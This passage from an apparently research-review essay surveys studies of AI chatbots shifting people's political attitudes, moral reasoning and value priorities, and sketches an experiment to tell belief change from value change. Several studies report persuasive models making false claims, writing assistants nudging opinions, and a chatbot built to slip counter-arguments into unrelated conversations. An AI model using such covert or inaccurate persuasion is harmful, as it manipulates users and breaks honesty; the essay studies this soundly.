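Many of the claims were also false. Fact-checking rated 81% of them as accurate overall, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, since another model made more of them when told to make things up but was no more persuasive. Some participants still left with attitudes based partly on false beliefs, and nobody can tell from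 the attitudes alone how many participants would have kept them after a correction.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues tried to change 2,306 Americans' choice of candidate by having them talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that they worked better when they dealt with policies than with the candidate's personality. Similar experiments on elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results, and one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs found shifts of more than 10 points. A preference between candidates combines beliefs about what each would do with opinions about what is worth doing, so it is even harder to interpret than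 support for one policy.

Much of the influence wore off within a month. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained where Hackenburg and colleagues checked, and about a third remained in the US election study. People can forget facts, and they can also lose a new enthusiasm, so fading shows how long a change lasted but not whether it was a change in beliefs or in values.

Conversation and tailoring don't always make AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither messages customized to the reader nor interactive messages that encouraged reflection were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring, less than half a point on average, but they found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

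Arguments that appeal directly to values can have mixed effects. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot argued about US defence spending. Moderates often lowered the amount they favoured, especially when the chatbot talked about spending the money on domestic priorities, while some people with strong views moved the other way. Even the moderates may have kept their values, since a person who has always cared about schools can decide to cut the defence budget when reminded that the money could go to schools.

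AI can change people's behaviour as well as their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects, including on signing real petitions. The signatures make it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers, but we can't tell from a signature alone whether someone has learned something or now cares more about the cause.

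### Sentences that finish themselves

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey.

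*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and felons' voting rights, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent the shift.

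These results are harder to attribute to learning, because a suggested half-sentence contains little evidence about the death penalty. Psychologists have long held that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, so a person who has just written three paragraphs against the death penalty may conclude that she opposes it. But the suggestions can also contain reasons she hadn't thought of. Both studies measured attitudes to policies or to social media, and neither tested whether participants had come to weigh values differently, such as mercy against deterrence.

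### What happens outside the survey

People in survey experiments talk about politics because researchers pay them to, so Velez and colleagues tested a persuasive chatbot in ordinary use. They built their own and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the same version for four weeks. Then some participants' chatbots began to argue against the participants' own opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs.

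After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the chatbot's direction, which is only just distinguishable from zero. In a comparison group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have changed the result by about one percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

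The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the people with the persuasive chatbot ever had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page. If the whole effect came from those 60%, it still averaged only 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057, among them. The comparison overstates the single conversation's advantage a little, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as much in a month as the effects in the British experiments did, about 0.14 would be left, still several times the overall effect of 0.034.

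This result is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into conversations about other things, but less so about the councillor, who goes to her adviser to discuss the road and the park. Her conversations are more like the single open conversation in the experiment. The experiment also covered only one policy. The researchers measured support for that policy and agreement that everyone should have enough income to live on, which is closer to an end than a policy is, but they combined the answers into one index.

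Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their categories, value judgment distortion potential, covers conversations in which a user hands moral judgments to the AI. Severe cases, such as a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases a day. The users nearly always asked for the AI's verdict and rarely argued with it.

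That category records how people use a chatbot, not what they believe or value afterwards. Many of the verdicts were also about other people's character, for example that a partner was manipulative, which is at least partly a factual claim about the partner's behavior. Sharma and colleagues looked for users whose value judgments had actually become distorted and found none, although some users had adopted false beliefs or regretted sending messages the AI had written. They warn against reading much into this result, because their method could detect distortion only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

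AI may also affect which questions people work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), accepted by Nature, reports that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't, while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. The researchers measured publications, which are choices, like moves in Go, and they could not fully establish that AI caused the differences in papers and citations.

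Incentives could explain the narrowing without any change in what scientists want. Suppose a biologist values a paper on her favourite question at 2 and a paper on a question that suits AI at 1. If she can write one paper a year on either, she works on her favourite. If AI lets her write three a year on the other question, those are worth 3 to her and she switches, though her values haven't changed. To find out whether her values had also changed, someone would have to ask which question she would choose if she could write the same number of papers on either.

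### Two attempts to measure the weights

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how people weigh their goals against each other. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming someone, and another that reasoned from consequences. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and made their own judgment about each dilemma.

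In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better result overall, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act leads to a worse result, so both count against it. Comparing the two sets gives separate scores for concern with consequences, U, and concern with rules, D:

U = (share of acts rejected when harm doesn't pay) − (share rejected when it does)

D = (share of acts rejected when harm pays) / (1 − U)

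Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do more harm than good, and five of the ten that do more good than harm, has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If she later rejects only three of the second ten, her U rises to 0.6 and her D falls to 0.75. D can't be calculated for someone who judges entirely by consequences, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people.

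In the first experiment, with 124 people, each chatbot raised participants' scores for its own way of reasoning. Two weeks later, the gap between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.53 for concern with rules, and from 0.98 to 0.73 for concern with consequences. Regression to the mean can't explain these gaps, because participants were randomly assigned. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have remembered their conclusions rather than applied a new way of reasoning.

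A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether the influence spread to subjects the chatbots had not discussed. Participants rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot made people more concerned with rules, which in turn made them less inclined to vote for each of the 11 policies. The other chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who worry about breaking moral rules will avoid approving anything new that might wrong someone. A change in values should spread to new subjects, but it is odd that the same change would count against both abortion rights and gun restrictions. The conversations may instead have made people more cautious.

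Beliefs can affect these scores too. As Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, a participant may reject a harmful act because she doubts that it would produce the promised result. A chatbot would raise her U whether it convinced her that the plan would work or that results matter more.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked people about their values directly, using a standard questionnaire that covers 19 values and shows which ones a person puts first. Their 200 American participants gave advice on three real dilemmas in turn and filled in a version of the questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma, some talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text that the researchers had put together from the same models' output. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

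Right after the conversation, people who had talked to a chatbot gave personal aims, such as success, more priority relative to social aims than people who had read the text did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had nearly disappeared.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a conversation with AI can change how people rank their values, though the change had faded by the next task. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active during a particular judgment from a person's underlying priorities, which usually change over years. A brief shift may still matter if someone makes a decision before it wears off. The shift also happened without any attempt to persuade, so a test only for persuasive chatbots would miss it. Lasting shifts are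 possible in principle. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier half-hour exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### An experiment that could tell learning from value change

Researchers couldn't separate beliefs from tastes using Go records because the records contained only choices. An experimenter can ask about each separately. For example, the minister was choosing between plan A, with 10,000 homes on 500 hectares of farmland, and plan B, with 6,000 homes on 100 hectares. Before any conversation, the researchers would ask how many homes she expects from each plan. They would then give her a series of imaginary plans, whose numbers she is to take as given, to find the point at which she is indifferent. If she would give up at most 125 hectares for another thousand homes, her weight on farmland, c, is 100 / 125 = 0.8.

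She then talks to a chatbot that argues for plan B, and the researchers ask everything again. Afterwards they correct any false claims the chatbot made, check that she accepts the corrections, and ask a third time. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Homes she expects from A | Her weight c | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
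| After the conversation | 9,000 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| After the corrections | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A's lead fell by 1.4 points during the conversation. The lower forecast accounts for 1.0 of that and the higher weight for 0.4. A survey that recorded only which plan she preferred would have shown that the chatbot changed her mind and the corrections changed it back, but not that she now values farmland more than she did before.

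If c had returned to 0.8 along with the forecast, the higher weight would have depended on the false claim, and the change would have been a belief update after all. For example, the chatbot might have told her that the country was running out of land to grow food. Correcting falsehoods is not enough to rule out a belief update, because a chatbot can also raise c by telling her only the true facts that favour farmland. The researchers would also have to give her the main facts on the other side. They would have to ask whether she believes the numbers in the imaginary plans too, because otherwise her doubts about them would look like values.

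The comparison groups matter as much as the questions. The researchers should choose at random which plan the chatbot argues for, and another group should discuss the same plans with a chatbot that takes no side. Some people should answer the questions three times without talking to a chatbot, to show how much answers change on their own. The experiment would also need about 390 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is many more people than Teng and colleagues or Rahman and colleagues had.

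A few weeks later, the researchers would measure c again, using plans for a different region so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer. Then they would show the minister her earlier figure and the chatbot's instructions, and ask which weight she wants to keep.

Existing studies have parts of this design:

| | What people reported | Were the facts fixed? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
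| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitudes to policies | No | One month later |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgments of cases | No | Two weeks later |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among values | No | One task later |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judgments that separate rules from consequences | Yes, if people believed them | Two weeks later |

Another approach is to hold people's values constant instead of the facts. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the researchers told participants what to prefer, so a persuader could succeed only by revealing the right information. In a later experiment, participants used their own values, which the persuader could also try to change, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than human persuaders. Persuaders succeeded if the participant chose their proposal, which could happen because the participant's beliefs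 changed or because their values did. The researchers had already surveyed participants to estimate their values, so repeating the survey after the conversation would be a simple way to check whether those values had changed.

Lyu and colleagues come closest overall, because they state the consequences in their dilemmas and separately score two things that people weigh against each other. Neither they nor Rahman and colleagues corrected what the chatbots had told people and then measured again. A follow-up could do this, test people on new dilemmas two weeks later, and ask them how likely they think each promised result is.
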